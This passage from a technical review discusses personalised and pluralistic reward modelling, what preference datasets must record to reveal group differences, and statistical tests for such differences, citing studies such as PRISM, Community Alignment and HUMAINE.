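| SynthesizeMe | 62.8% | 69.8% |
| P-GenRM | 65.3% | 72.7% |
| P-GenRM, average of 24 scores | 68.1% | 75.9% |

Three of the personalised models did clearly worse than the pooled one. They may have had too little data per person, so their results don't prove that people have the same tastes. P-GenRM beat the pooled model by 2 points on PRISM and 5.5 on Chatbot Arena, and both differences were at least about twice their standard error. Its advantage is probably smaller on ordinary choices, because the test used choices on which people's tastes matter.

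Some of that advantage might come from P-GenRM's longer reasoning rather than from information about the person. In another test, which helps separate these explanations, the researchers sorted users into 50 clusters and had P-GenRM judge responses using only the histories of eight similar users from the same cluster. Accuracy on PRISM fell to 57.7 per cent, from 65.3 per cent with the person's own history. This is fairly good evidence that individuals' choices differ in stable ways that their clusters don't capture, although a person's own history may also help because it covers the same subjects.

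Similar users were more helpful as a supplement. Averaging 16 scores based on the person's own history gave 66.7 per cent, and adding eight based on similar users raised this to 68.1 per cent. But averaging 32 scores from the person's own history gave 67.7 per cent, so the clusters added little. Zhang and colleagues also say a plot of the users shows "distinct clusters", but their algorithm would divide any population into 50 groups.

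Continuous models have had some success with real people too. *LoRe* divided the PRISM participants into 643 whose choices helped to train the basic rewards and 643 new ones, and reports 71.0 per cent accuracy. It also reports beating other personalised models, including PAL and VPL. Its accuracy isn't comparable with the figures in the table, because the two teams tested their models on different selections of choices.

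Using a person's own history improves predictions by a few percentage points over the pooled reward, and the best-documented gain from clusters is smaller. These experiments don't settle whether clusters or continuous weights describe people better, because the models also differ in size, training and data. The evidence on whether people form distinct groups, including the single peak in the five-country survey and the taxometric studies of women and men, is at least as consistent with a continuum.

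### Several rewards without identities

Most preference datasets don't record who made each choice, but a developer can still learn a set of rewards that reproduces how people's opinions divide. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of rewards that score a response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, rewards with 70 per cent of the total weight should score A higher.

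The researchers prove that the number of rewards needed for a given average error doesn't depend on the number of annotators. Their training method adds rewards one at a time, training each to reduce the errors left by the previous ones. They tested it on three datasets of human choices and one based on the scores of existing reward models. In each, two to four rewards matched the division of opinion better than any single reward could if it treated every pair as a unanimous choice of the higher-scoring response.

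That comparison does not prove that people have different tastes. Suppose each person picks A 60 per cent of the time. A single reward that always predicts A has a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16, while two opposed rewards with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have zero error. But a single Bradley-Terry reward can also predict 60 per cent exactly.

The learned rewards don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people either. Suppose people are evenly split on two pairs of responses, one differing in warmth and the other in length. The people who want warmth might all want short responses, or they might all want long ones. Both cases produce the same even splits, so we can't tell them apart using data that doesn't record who made each choice. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this and aim only to reproduce the division of opinion. A developer can use their method to offer a range of responses, but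 not to find out who wants which.

### The case for demographic labels

One advantage of demographic labels over models of individuals and clusters is that they are available before a person has made any choices. Suppose that members of one group pick the warmer response 60 per cent of the time on average, and members of another 40 per cent, with individuals in each group varying around these rates by a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A hierarchical model would give the group average about as much weight as five of a person's own choices.

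| Choices the person has made | How much the group label changes the prediction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points |
| 5 | 10 points |
| 20 | 4 points |

The label helps most with a new user and soon becomes less important. It may never become useless, since Sorensen and colleagues found that value profiles and demographic traits together generally predicted ratings best. The example also assumes a large gap between the groups. Most measured gaps between women and men are smaller, so the label would help less even at the start.

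Labels are also essential for measuring harm to a group, even when they are almost useless for predicting individuals. If 53 per cent of women and 47 per cent of men prefer A to B, guessing a person's choice from their gender is right only 53 per cent of the time. But in a sample of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, that 6-point gap would be more than two and a half times its standard error. Researchers who had recorded gender could then conclude with reasonable confidence that women and men differ on this pair, which they couldn't do without that information.

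Personalised models need the same check, because they may learn some people's preferences less accurately than others'. Zhang and colleagues report that P-GenRM's accuracy, averaged equally over their 50 clusters, was almost the same as its overall accuracy. They take this as a sign that it serves minorities well, but accuracy in individual clusters ranged from 58 to 75 per cent. The clusters also came from the system's own descriptions of users, so the test could miss lower accuracy for women or a religious minority if these people were spread across many clusters.

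A developer can use group labels to measure harm without using them to predict what someone wants. Sorensen and colleagues recommend keeping these two uses separate. They argue that people often don't choose their demographic traits, such as where they were born, and that it may be fairer to represent them by values they endorse. But they warn that a value profile is a guess about someone's beliefs, which that person may not want a company to make or store. They suggest letting people write or correct their own profiles.

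## What preference data must contain for group differences to show

Developers can check whether a reward model fails a group only if they know which choices that group made. Many feedback datasets don't record this. Some also don't record which choices came from the same person, or don't include any responses judged by more than one person. Later analysis can't supply the missing information.

### Three datasets compared

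Zhang and colleagues compare their Community Alignment dataset with PRISM and with HH, the "helpful and harmless" data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. In the table, one comparison is a set of responses that someone judged together.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Shows who made each choice | No | Yes | Yes |
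| Annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473, in two countries | 2,215, in five countries |
| Median comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

HH has six times as many comparisons as PRISM, but it can't show whether women and men choose differently, because it doesn't identify each annotator's gender or which choices came from the same person. PRISM identifies both, but its participants wrote their own prompts, so women and men rarely judged the same responses.

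Community Alignment gave annotators some prompts chosen in advance and let them write others. Even ten annotators per prompt are too few to compare women and men on a single prompt. With five of each, the difference between their choices has a standard error of about 32 percentage points, so researchers have to combine many prompts. Annotators also explained 44 per cent of their choices, and these explanations can help show whether two people who disagreed wanted different things or noticed different facts.

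How much a dataset must record depends on what researchers want to learn. To compare group averages, they need only each person's gender and one choice, if women and men see the same responses. To check whether a shared reward ranks responses wrongly for women or men, they need the same information for many responses. To find clusters, or stable differences among people of the same gender, they need more than one simple choice per person.

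### Different populations, identical data

Suppose each person chooses once between responses A and B, and nobody records who they are. These two populations produce the same result:

half prefer A by d, half prefer B by d: ½σ(d) + ½σ(−d) = ½

everyone is indifferent: σ(0) = ½

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that single choices between two responses can't reveal how tastes are distributed. They use an example in which the two halves of a population give responses exactly opposite scores, so every pair splits evenly no matter how many people are asked or how many responses are added. Recording gender would expose the division if one half were women and the other men, but not if each half contained equal numbers of both.

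Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, calculate exactly how much such data leave open. For each person, they take the chance of choosing A minus the chance of choosing B. The average of this number across people is μ, and its variance is τ, which measures lasting disagreement between people. They also define α, the share of answers that would be "no preference" if people weren't forced to choose. Anonymous choices reveal μ, but they only set limits on the other two:

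α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

If 70 per cent of choices favour A, μ is 0.4 and τ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.84. It is 0 if everyone picks A 70 per cent of the time, and 0.84 if 70 per cent of people always pick A and the rest never do. If 95 per cent of choices favour A, τ can't exceed 0.19. The closer the overall split is to even, the more lasting disagreement there could be between people.

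### Asking the same person again

Researchers can measure τ by asking some people the same question twice:

τ = 2 × (how often two people disagree − how often one person's two answers disagree).

Asking each person to make the same comparison twice would distinguish the first section's two populations, which both have an agreement rate of about 73 per cent. People who share a taste but make mistakes would repeat their own choice only about 73 per cent of the time, while people who have opposite tastes and never make mistakes would always repeat it.

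The formula assumes that people don't remember their first answer. Someone who picks at random and then repeats the answer to seem consistent looks the same as someone with a firm preference. Researchers can reduce this problem by waiting before they ask again and by swapping the order of the responses.

Asking someone the same question repeatedly can't show whether they have no preference or keep changing their mind, so Saravanan and colleagues also recommend letting people decline to choose. Without that option, the HUMAINE project would have missed that older people were more likely to declare ties.

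Saravanan and colleagues simulated cases that called for three different reactions: averaging out noise, personalising the system, or asking people for more information. With anonymous choices alone, they could identify the right reaction little better than by guessing. They could do so reliably only when the data included both repeated questions and a "no preference" option. They built the simulated data to match their assumptions, so the test confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how consistently real people answer.

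### How many repeats are enough

Repeated choices also help when a minority feels strongly. In the earlier example, where 60 per cent of people prefer X by 2 units and 40 per cent prefer Y by 4, single choices look the same as if everyone slightly preferred X. If each person chooses twice, 47 per cent of people choose X both times in the divided population, compared with 29 per cent in the uniform one.

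Two choices per person are enough to tell these populations apart, but not to work out that Y has the higher average value. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how many are. If p is a person's chance of choosing X and q is their chance of choosing Y, the Bradley-Terry model implies that

value of X − value of Y = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …

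Here p² is the chance that X wins twice in a row, p³ three times in a row, and so on. With k choices per person, a researcher can estimate the first k terms and average them over everyone. In the example with X and Y, the sum correctly favours Y only once it includes at least twelve terms. Someone with a preference of 4 units picks their favourite 98 per cent of the time, and it takes many choices to distinguish that from 95 per cent.

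Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats must grow with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average value that the researcher wants to detect. Halving the gap therefore adds a roughly fixed number of repeats. A simpler method, which estimates each person's preference within a fixed range and averages the results, can need four times as many. One of their methods randomly varies the number of choices per person. In simulations, it needed between 1 and 2.24 choices per person on average, although a few people had to make many more.

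Existing data are rarely detailed enough for any of these methods. Aiyer and Shao note that a Chatbot Arena dataset from January 2024 contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per person.

### Choosing among three responses

Few people will want to answer the same question 12 times. Chidambaram and colleagues show that researchers can instead ask each person once to pick the best of three responses. Suppose half of a population scores A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half scores them at −2, 0 and 2. Every pair splits 50:50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But the two populations differ when people choose among all three:

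| Population | Choose A | Choose B | Choose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Few people in the divided population pick B because it is everyone's second choice. A single set of three responses can't show that the population is divided, because people who all liked A and C equally and B less could produce the same 44, 12 and 44 per cent. Without C, however, those people would choose A over B 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the divided population. Researchers therefore need to vary the sets of responses.

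Chidambaram and colleagues use a general result from econometrics. If enough people each make one choice among at least three varied responses, their choices will reveal the whole distribution of tastes. The proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, and that the prompts and responses people see don't depend on their tastes. PRISM violates the second assumption because participants chose what to talk about.

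In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a model in which people's scores follow a multivariate bell curve. They prove that choices between two responses can't show whether people who like one response also tend to like another, but that choices among three can.

Offering people three options instead of two may bring only a modest practical gain. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, who each made one choice. They trained a set of models on choices between two options, and the best model for each of the opposed personalities predicted 51.5 and 55.0 per cent of its choices. Training on choices among three options raised both figures to 58.4 per cent, still far below the 76.0 and 77.3 per cent for models trained with knowledge of each person's personality.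 For the third personality, accuracy fell slightly, from 65.1 to 63.4 per cent.

Many developers already collect more information about annotators' choices than they use. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank several responses at once, and annotators for Community Alignment saw four. Developers usually split these answers into separate pairs, which discards the extra information.

### Linking choices to people

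Researchers need information about the annotators to tell who holds which taste, because a distribution of tastes doesn't show this. Shirali and colleagues show what a developer can do with different amounts of this information when building one chatbot to maximise average value.

Knowing that two choices came from the same person is enough for a rough correction, even if the choices concern different responses. A model learns how often people who make one choice also make another. It can then predict how often someone would make the same choice twice, which gives an estimate of how much people's preferences vary on a given pair of responses. This is less reliable than asking people twice because it depends on the model's predictions.

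Preference data is most informative when one person from every "user type" judges each pair of responses. Suppose there are two equally common types, one that prefers X by 2 units and one that prefers Y by 4. They agree only 13 per cent of the time, but 88 per cent of those agreements favour Y, which has the higher average value. Shirali and colleagues prove that a version of DPO trained only on unanimous choices produces the chatbot with the highest average value across types. In this example, it would discard 87 per cent of the data. They also prove that with more than three types, no such method of training the chatbot directly, without a reward model, can use the disagreements and keep this guarantee. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

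Everyone of the same type has the same reward. Rewards differ among women and among men, so neither group is a type in this sense, and one woman's answer can't stand in for all women's.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need annotators' identities during training. The method represents each choice as the difference between the preferred and rejected options, and looks for the main directions in which these differences vary. The researchers tested it on simulated driving and robot control, not chatbots.

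This doesn't contradict the impossibility results. Reversing a choice only flips the sign of the difference, so the directions depend mostly on which options people saw. The directions describe ways people might disagree, but not how many people are on each side. Adapting to a new user still requires asking that person several questions and knowing that the answers came from them.

### When every response expresses the same values

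Detailed records are of little use if the responses are too similar. Suppose someone who wants a religious answer about grief has to choose among four secular ones. They may pick the best written, and a secular person may pick the same one, in which case the data would show no difference between them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the selection of responses to show annotators as part of "ballot design", along with the instructions annotators receive.

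Chatbots often produce sets of responses like these. Zhang and colleagues sampled answers to everyday prompts from 21 models. On average, 15 per cent of a model's sets of four answers included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30 per cent included at least one that expressed survival values, such as economic security. Increasing the randomness of the sampling didn't reliably make the values more varied.

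The researchers then asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the two figures to 60 and 53 per cent, although the instruction didn't mention either kind of value. They call the method negatively correlated sampling, because each response makes another of the same kind less likely.

To test whether this affects training, Zhang and colleagues used three sets of responses to PRISM's opening prompts: ordinary samples from Llama 3.3, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and deliberately diverse responses from Llama 3.3. GPT-4o labelled which response best expressed a chosen value, such as traditional or secular. They trained two Llama models on these labels by several methods, including DPO, and compared the results with the same models without this training.

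Models trained on ordinary samples expressed the chosen value more strongly than untrained models about as often as chance would predict. Training on PRISM's original responses did little better, even though they came from 21 models. Models trained on the deliberately diverse responses expressed the value more strongly than untrained models about 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues used the same GPT-4o judge to label the training data and evaluate the trained models, so that a difference between judges couldn't affect the results. This is a fair way to compare the three sets of responses, but the models could learn any quirk of the judge in training and then be rewarded for it in the evaluation. On 120 comparisons that the researchers had labelled by hand, the judge matched their labels 85.8 per cent of the time for traditional and secular values and 78.3 per cent for survival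 and self-expression. The win rates therefore don't show that people with traditional values would prefer the models trained for them.

The experiment is still good evidence that similar responses can hide group differences. This may partly explain the small gender gaps in audits that used PRISM, since women and men can't disagree much about responses that barely differ.

Deliberately diverse responses can make disagreement look more common than it is in ordinary use. In the researchers' population survey, Americans chose the default response over those written to express particular values 61 per cent of the time, and Indians did so 35 per cent of the time. A developer needs both diverse and ordinary responses to find out whether people differ and how often it matters. In the first turn of Community Alignment, annotators see three diverse responses and one default.

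### Who takes part and what they disclose

Zhang and colleagues hired the Community Alignment annotators through a data-labelling platform, paid them $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country, and gave them training and attention tests. The balanced part of the dataset is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education or region, which their population survey also balanced. People who do this work may also judge responses more carefully than ordinary users.

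Even a large dataset can have too few people from a small group to show how their preferences differ. The balanced part of Community Alignment has about 440 people per country, so a group that makes up 2 per cent of a country's population would supply about nine of them, perhaps four or five women. Developers can recruit extra people from small groups, then give each of them less weight when estimating results for the whole population. The extra recruitment is necessary because weighting cannot supply the opinions of people who never took part.

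The more traits a dataset records, the easier it is to identify the people in it. Orlikowski and colleagues found that models could recognise individual annotators from unusual combinations of age, gender, ethnicity and education. But researchers need data on these combinations to study small groups. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, sets stricter conditions for processing data on ethnicity, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation than for data on gender or age.

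Much of the analysis in this section requires only a random ID number for each person. Developers need sensitive traits to check results by group, but they can store them separately, use broad categories and let people decline to answer. If people with some traits decline more often, the remaining sample becomes less representative. An ID number also doesn't guarantee anonymity, because people who write their own prompts may reveal who they are.

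### Choosing whom to ask next

Developers can save money by letting an AI system predict most people's choices and asking real people only about the rest, but they then have to decide whom to ask. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove that maximizing the labels' average accuracy can leave one group's preferences badly represented, even when the budget is large enough to represent every group adequately.

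Their method gives more weight to people whose choices the AI system seems to predict poorly, and to any group that the developer wants to prioritise. It estimates the error of each prediction as

μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²,

where p is the AI system's predicted chance that a person will choose the first response, and μ is the average prediction of several other models. If p is 0.9 and the other models average 0.5, the estimated error is 0.41. If they also average 0.9, it is only 0.09, so the method would ask about the first case before the second.

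In one test, the "real" labels were the synthetic preferences of invented people, and the researchers revealed existing labels instead of asking anyone new. They gave priority to a chosen group and to people whose preferences were poorly represented. Using "real" labels for 20 per cent of the comparisons closed 75 to 86 per cent of the average gap between a chatbot trained entirely on AI predictions and one trained entirely on "real" labels.

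The method could also miss the people whose answers are most needed. If all the models make the same stereotyped prediction about a group, the estimated error will be small even when the prediction is wrong. For example, if every model gives a 90 per cent chance that a woman will choose the warmer response when her true chance is 10 per cent, the estimated error is 0.09 but the actual error is 0.73. Occhipinti and colleagues found such stereotypes when they gave models an annotator's gender or ethnicity. A developer who uses such a method should therefore also ask some people chosen at random, to catch these errors and to measure differences between groups without the distortion of a selective sample.

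## Tests to run before training a shared reward model

Once a dataset links choices to people, a developer can look for group differences before training the reward model that everyone will share. The tests below are in a deliberate order, because each result affects how to read the next:

1. Repeat some questions to see how stable people's answers are.
2. Test whether two groups' choices differ by more than chance would explain.
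3. Estimate the size of the difference with a hierarchical model.
4. Compare one reward with group-specific rewards on people the models haven't seen.
5. Train on one group and test on the other.
6. Count the pairs on which the groups prefer opposite responses.

### Ask some questions twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer used stored information about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 74 per cent where they had originally called one answer much better, and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better. With so few people, the overall figure could easily be off by 11 points or more.

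The rate at which people repeat their own choices limits how well any reward model can predict them. If people make the same choice 68 per cent of the time when shown the same pair again, even a model that knew everyone's tendencies exactly could predict at most 80 per cent of choices. It would reach 80 per cent only if everyone picked their favourite 80 per cent of the time on every pair, which gives a repeat rate of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

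Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement with τ, which is twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person, asked twice, gives different answers. If two people disagree on 40 per cent of pairs and one person changes their answer on 32 per cent, τ is 2 × (0.40 − 0.32) = 0.16. In that case, the chance of choosing a given response varies between people with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If the two rates are equal in a large sample, there is no lasting disagreement for gender or any other label to explain, and the developer can stop testing.

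Repeat rates for each group are also useful, because a reward model will agree less with a group that chooses less consistently. But a developer needs about 1,300 repeated comparisons from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between repeat rates of 68 and 73 per cent.

Annotators can answer consistently even when they interpret a question differently from how the developer meant it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of annotators who understand "helpful" as informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. If women and men tended to understand the word differently, their choices would differ, but clearer instructions could remove the difference. To check for this, a developer can ask about several specific qualities as well as overall helpfulness. The developer can also reword the question to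 find answers that change with the wording.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Removing the same number of annotators at random would also change some verdicts, so a developer considering this filter should compare its effect with that of random removal. The developer should also check whether the filter removes more people from one group than another.

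### Test whether two groups choose differently

Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, developed a test that doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model or any other pattern in people's choices. Suppose k women and k men judge a pair of responses, and X women and Y men choose response A. The pair then contributes

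(X² − X + Y² − Y) / (2(k − 1)) − XY / k

to the test statistic, which is the sum over all pairs. (The general version allows different numbers of women and men.) If 7 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men choose A, the contribution is 0.2. If 5 of each choose A, it is −0.28. A simple squared gap would always be positive or zero, even when only chance separated the groups. This formula corrects for that, so the average contribution is zero if women and men have the same preferences.

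Adding up each pair's contribution also keeps opposite differences from cancelling out. If women like A more than men do on half the pairs and less by the same amount on the other half, the average gap is zero, but the statistic still tends to be positive.

The test needs at least two women and two men per pair. Rastogi and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no test can work reliably when each group has judged each pair only once. In PRISM, women and men rarely judged the same pair. To use such data, a developer has to assume something that connects different pairs, for example that friendliness has the same effect on choices in all of them.

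When women and men judge the same prompts, a few people per pair of responses can be enough to detect a gap between the groups. For example, five women and five men could judge one pair for each of the 2,582 shared prompts in Community Alignment. If all their answers were independent, the test would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a typical gap of 9 percentage points.

### Shuffle people, not choices

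To judge whether the statistic is larger than chance would produce, the developer can run a permutation test:

1. Calculate the statistic with the real group labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the annotators, keeping each person's choices together.
3. Calculate the statistic again.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a statistic at least as large as the real one.

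Rastogi and colleagues describe two versions of the test. One shuffles single comparisons, and the other shuffles whole rankings, each from a different person. The first is suitable only if every comparison is independent. Suppose 50 women and 50 men each make 40 choices. Shuffling single choices spreads each person's 40 choices across both groups, so that person's habits influence both. The shuffled groups then look more alike than two real groups of 50 people would, so the test finds too many differences.

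The researchers found that people's direct comparisons differed from comparisons derived from their ratings (p = 0.003). This p-value may be too low, because they shuffled comparisons individually even though each worker had supplied at least six on average. Developers should still avoid collecting ratings from one group and direct comparisons from another, because the format could create a difference between the groups.

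In another test, Rastogi and colleagues shuffled whole rankings. They used data from 5,000 people who had ranked the same ten kinds of sushi, and found differences by gender, age and region. A significant result like this shows that two groups' preferences differ, but not that the difference is large enough to matter.

The ranking version also requires both groups to judge responses drawn the same way. HUMAINE violates this condition because it ran a separate tournament for each group and chose the next pair of models partly based on that group's earlier results.

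### How much data a small difference needs

Suppose a developer writes a friendly and a terse version of many answers. Women choose the friendly version 56 per cent of the time, and men 50 per cent. With 400 independent choices from each group, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.56 × 0.44 / 400 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 400) = 0.035,

so z, the gap divided by its standard error, is 0.06 / 0.035 = 1.7. The p-value is about 0.09, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a gap of 1 point in the opposite direction to one of 13 points in this direction. The study therefore hasn't shown that women and men agree.

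The table shows what the developer would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 6-point gap.

| Design | Choices per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| One choice per person | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| 20 choices per person, correlated at 0.05 | 2,100 | 105 |

The second design takes almost twice as many choices but only a tenth as many people, so it may be cheaper. The correlation of 0.05 is small, but it means that individuals' chances of choosing the friendly version vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 11 points, nearly twice the gap between the groups. Gender would account for only about 7 per cent of the stable variation between people.

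Even for a developer who was certain of the gap, knowing an annotator's gender would barely help predict the annotator's choices. It would reduce log loss by about 0.002 nats per choice, compared with the 0.69 nats of information in the outcome of a fair coin toss. It wouldn't improve accuracy at all, because guessing "friendly" for everyone is right 53 per cent of the time and no rule based on gender does better.

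Most women choose the friendly version and men are evenly split, so the two groups don't prefer opposite versions. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a reward model trained on both groups' feedback would score the friendly version 0.12 higher than the other. A model trained only on women's feedback would score it 0.24 higher, and one trained only on men's would score the two versions equally.

### Estimate the size of the difference

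HUMAINE provides a useful template for a hierarchical model. For a participant who compares chatbots i and j, Petrova and colleagues calculate the advantage of i as

η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (Δuᵢ − Δuⱼ) / √3.

Here θ is a chatbot's average skill, and Δu is the sum of its adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as a single one. The probabilities of the three outcomes are

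i wins: e^η / Z, tie: ν / Z, j wins: e^(−η) / Z, where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν,

and a larger ν makes ties more common.

Each demographic trait has its own spread parameter, which multiplies all the adjustments for that trait. If the spread for age is close to zero, all age groups have nearly the same preferences, while a large spread lets them differ a lot. The researchers call this parameter τ, but it is different from the τ for the repeated questions.

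The model starts from the assumption that the spread is probably small, with an average of 1/12. For two evenly matched chatbots, a spread of 1/12 on one trait would typically move a group's win rate by about 3 percentage points. The data can then raise or lower the estimate of the spread.

The spread can never be exactly zero, so a positive estimate isn't evidence that groups differ. A developer can shuffle the group labels among people and refit the model to see how large an estimate chance would produce. The model shrinks small groups' adjustments towards zero, so a small adjustment doesn't show that such a group agrees with everyone else.

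To test a reward, a developer can replace the chatbots with features of the responses. For friendliness, the model would be

log-odds of choosing A over B = (average effect + group adjustment + personal adjustment) × (friendliness of A − friendliness of B).

The personal adjustment accounts for the similarity among one person's choices. HUMAINE's formula doesn't include one, which matters little because its participants made only slightly more than one comparison each on average. In Community Alignment, the median is 67, so without the adjustment a few people's strong tastes could look like a group difference.

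### Predict the choices of new people

A hierarchical model can detect group differences that are too small to improve a reward model's predictions. To measure how much separate rewards help, the developer trains one pooled reward model and one for each group, then tests them on people whose choices were not in the training data. If the data were split by choice instead of by person, the models could learn individual habits and use them in the test.

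*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* split its participants into five sets, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then repeated this with ten random divisions. It used only the training participants to generate the criteria for scoring responses, so that no information about the test participants could leak in. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) used three groups of 20 simulated annotators, one preferring concise answers, one detailed and one technical. It set aside a quarter of the annotators for testing, or about five per group. Five real people would be far too few to represent a group.

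Each group-specific reward learns from only part of the data, so in this test it can predict worse than a pooled reward trained on everyone, even when the groups' tastes differ. Orlikowski and colleagues' control, which assigns people to random groups, also helps here. If rewards for women and men predict better than rewards for two random groups of the same sizes, gender carries some information. If they also predict better than the pooled reward, that information may be worth using.

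This comparison needs even more data than the direct test. In the friendly-or-terse example, it needs about 8,700 independent held-out choices for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit of knowing gender, while the direct test needs about 2,200 choices in total. If the developer finds no held-out gain, they can conclude that group labels aren't very useful for prediction, but not that the groups agree.

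### Train on one group and test on the other

The same models can show whether a reward model trained on one group's feedback also predicts the other group's preferences. The table gives invented accuracies for two reward models trained on equal amounts of data.

| Training data | Accuracy on women's choices | Accuracy on men's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Women's choices | 70% | 64% |
| Men's choices | 69% | 65% |

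Both reward models predict women's choices better than men's, perhaps because men chose less consistently or judged closer pairs. The important comparisons are within each column. Training on the other group's choices lowers accuracy by 1 point for both women and men, so the two models have learned nearly the same preferences.

If a reward model trained on women's choices predicted only 46 per cent of men's, the groups would disagree about which response is better on a large share of pairs. But accuracy can stay high when the groups' preferences reverse on only a few subjects. Suppose women and men agree on 95 per cent of pairs and split 55 to 45 in opposite directions on the rest. Training on the wrong group would lower accuracy by only half a percentage point, yet a shared reward model would go against the majority of one group on each of the disputed pairs.

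### Count order reversals

Counting the pairs on which most women prefer one response and most men prefer the other can mislead when few people judge each pair, because most of the reversals may be due to chance. If 60 per cent of each group prefer A, and five women and five men judge the pair, the two groups will have opposite majorities 43 per cent of the time.

One way to test whether reversals are due to chance is to shuffle the group labels among annotators and count again. If the real labels give 900 reversals and the shuffled ones give about 890, there is little sign of a real difference. Another is to find the reversals in half of the annotators, then check the same pairs in the other half. If the reversals were due to chance, the average gap between women and men on those pairs will be close to zero in the second half.

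Confirming a reversal on a particular pair takes much more data. If 55 per cent of women prefer A and 55 per cent of men prefer B, the developer needs roughly 600 women and 600 men to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming each majority. A developer can rarely collect that many ratings for every pair, so it makes sense to combine pairs that differ in the same way or concern the same subject.

The number of reversals doesn't show how much they matter, because a group that narrowly prefers B may be almost as happy with A. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each response as acceptable or unacceptable instead of choosing a winner. On 85 of 107 prompts, at least two of the three responses were acceptable to most of the people who judged them.

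Chua and colleagues found that 79 per cent of prompts had two or more acceptable responses. They interpret this as a sign that several answers can be valid from different cultural points of view, but their figures don't require that explanation. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses, and accepting the same share at random would have produced a figure of about 81 per cent. The study does show that forced choices can make people seem further apart than they are. If nearly everyone in both groups accepts the response that a shared reward favours, a reversal is a smaller problem than if one group finds that response offensive.

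### Find divided opinions without group labels

A developer whose dataset has no group labels can still look for responses that divide people, but an ordinary reward model is little help. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between a reward model's scores for two responses is a sign of divided opinion. They used AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a pair that divides people as more divisive than a pair that doesn't. Their Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

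*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes to give each response a range of scores instead of one. In the simplest version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is again the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A large σ suggests that something the reward model can't see affects how people judge the response. The paper calls this "hidden context", and summarises its effect with

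r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of σ²).

An r² near 1 means that the text of the prompt and response explains nearly all the variation in scores. The researchers tested the measure on Anthropic's HH data, in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for models trained on helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for both together. The method detected that the data mixed two goals, although the training data did not identify which goal applied to each pair.

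Hidden context can also include annotators' mistakes and passing moods, so a low r² is a reason to repeat some questions but doesn't prove that groups disagree.

Zhang and colleagues improved on this detector by training on every annotator's judgement, including ties and whether a preference was slight or strong. Their detector subtracts a multiple of the two standard deviations from the gap between the means, and treats a low result as a sign that annotators disagree. On MultiPref, its AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.55 for the earlier method. On HelpSteer2, the two were nearly equal at 0.58 and 0.57, and a model that predicted the full distribution of annotators' ratings reached 0.65.

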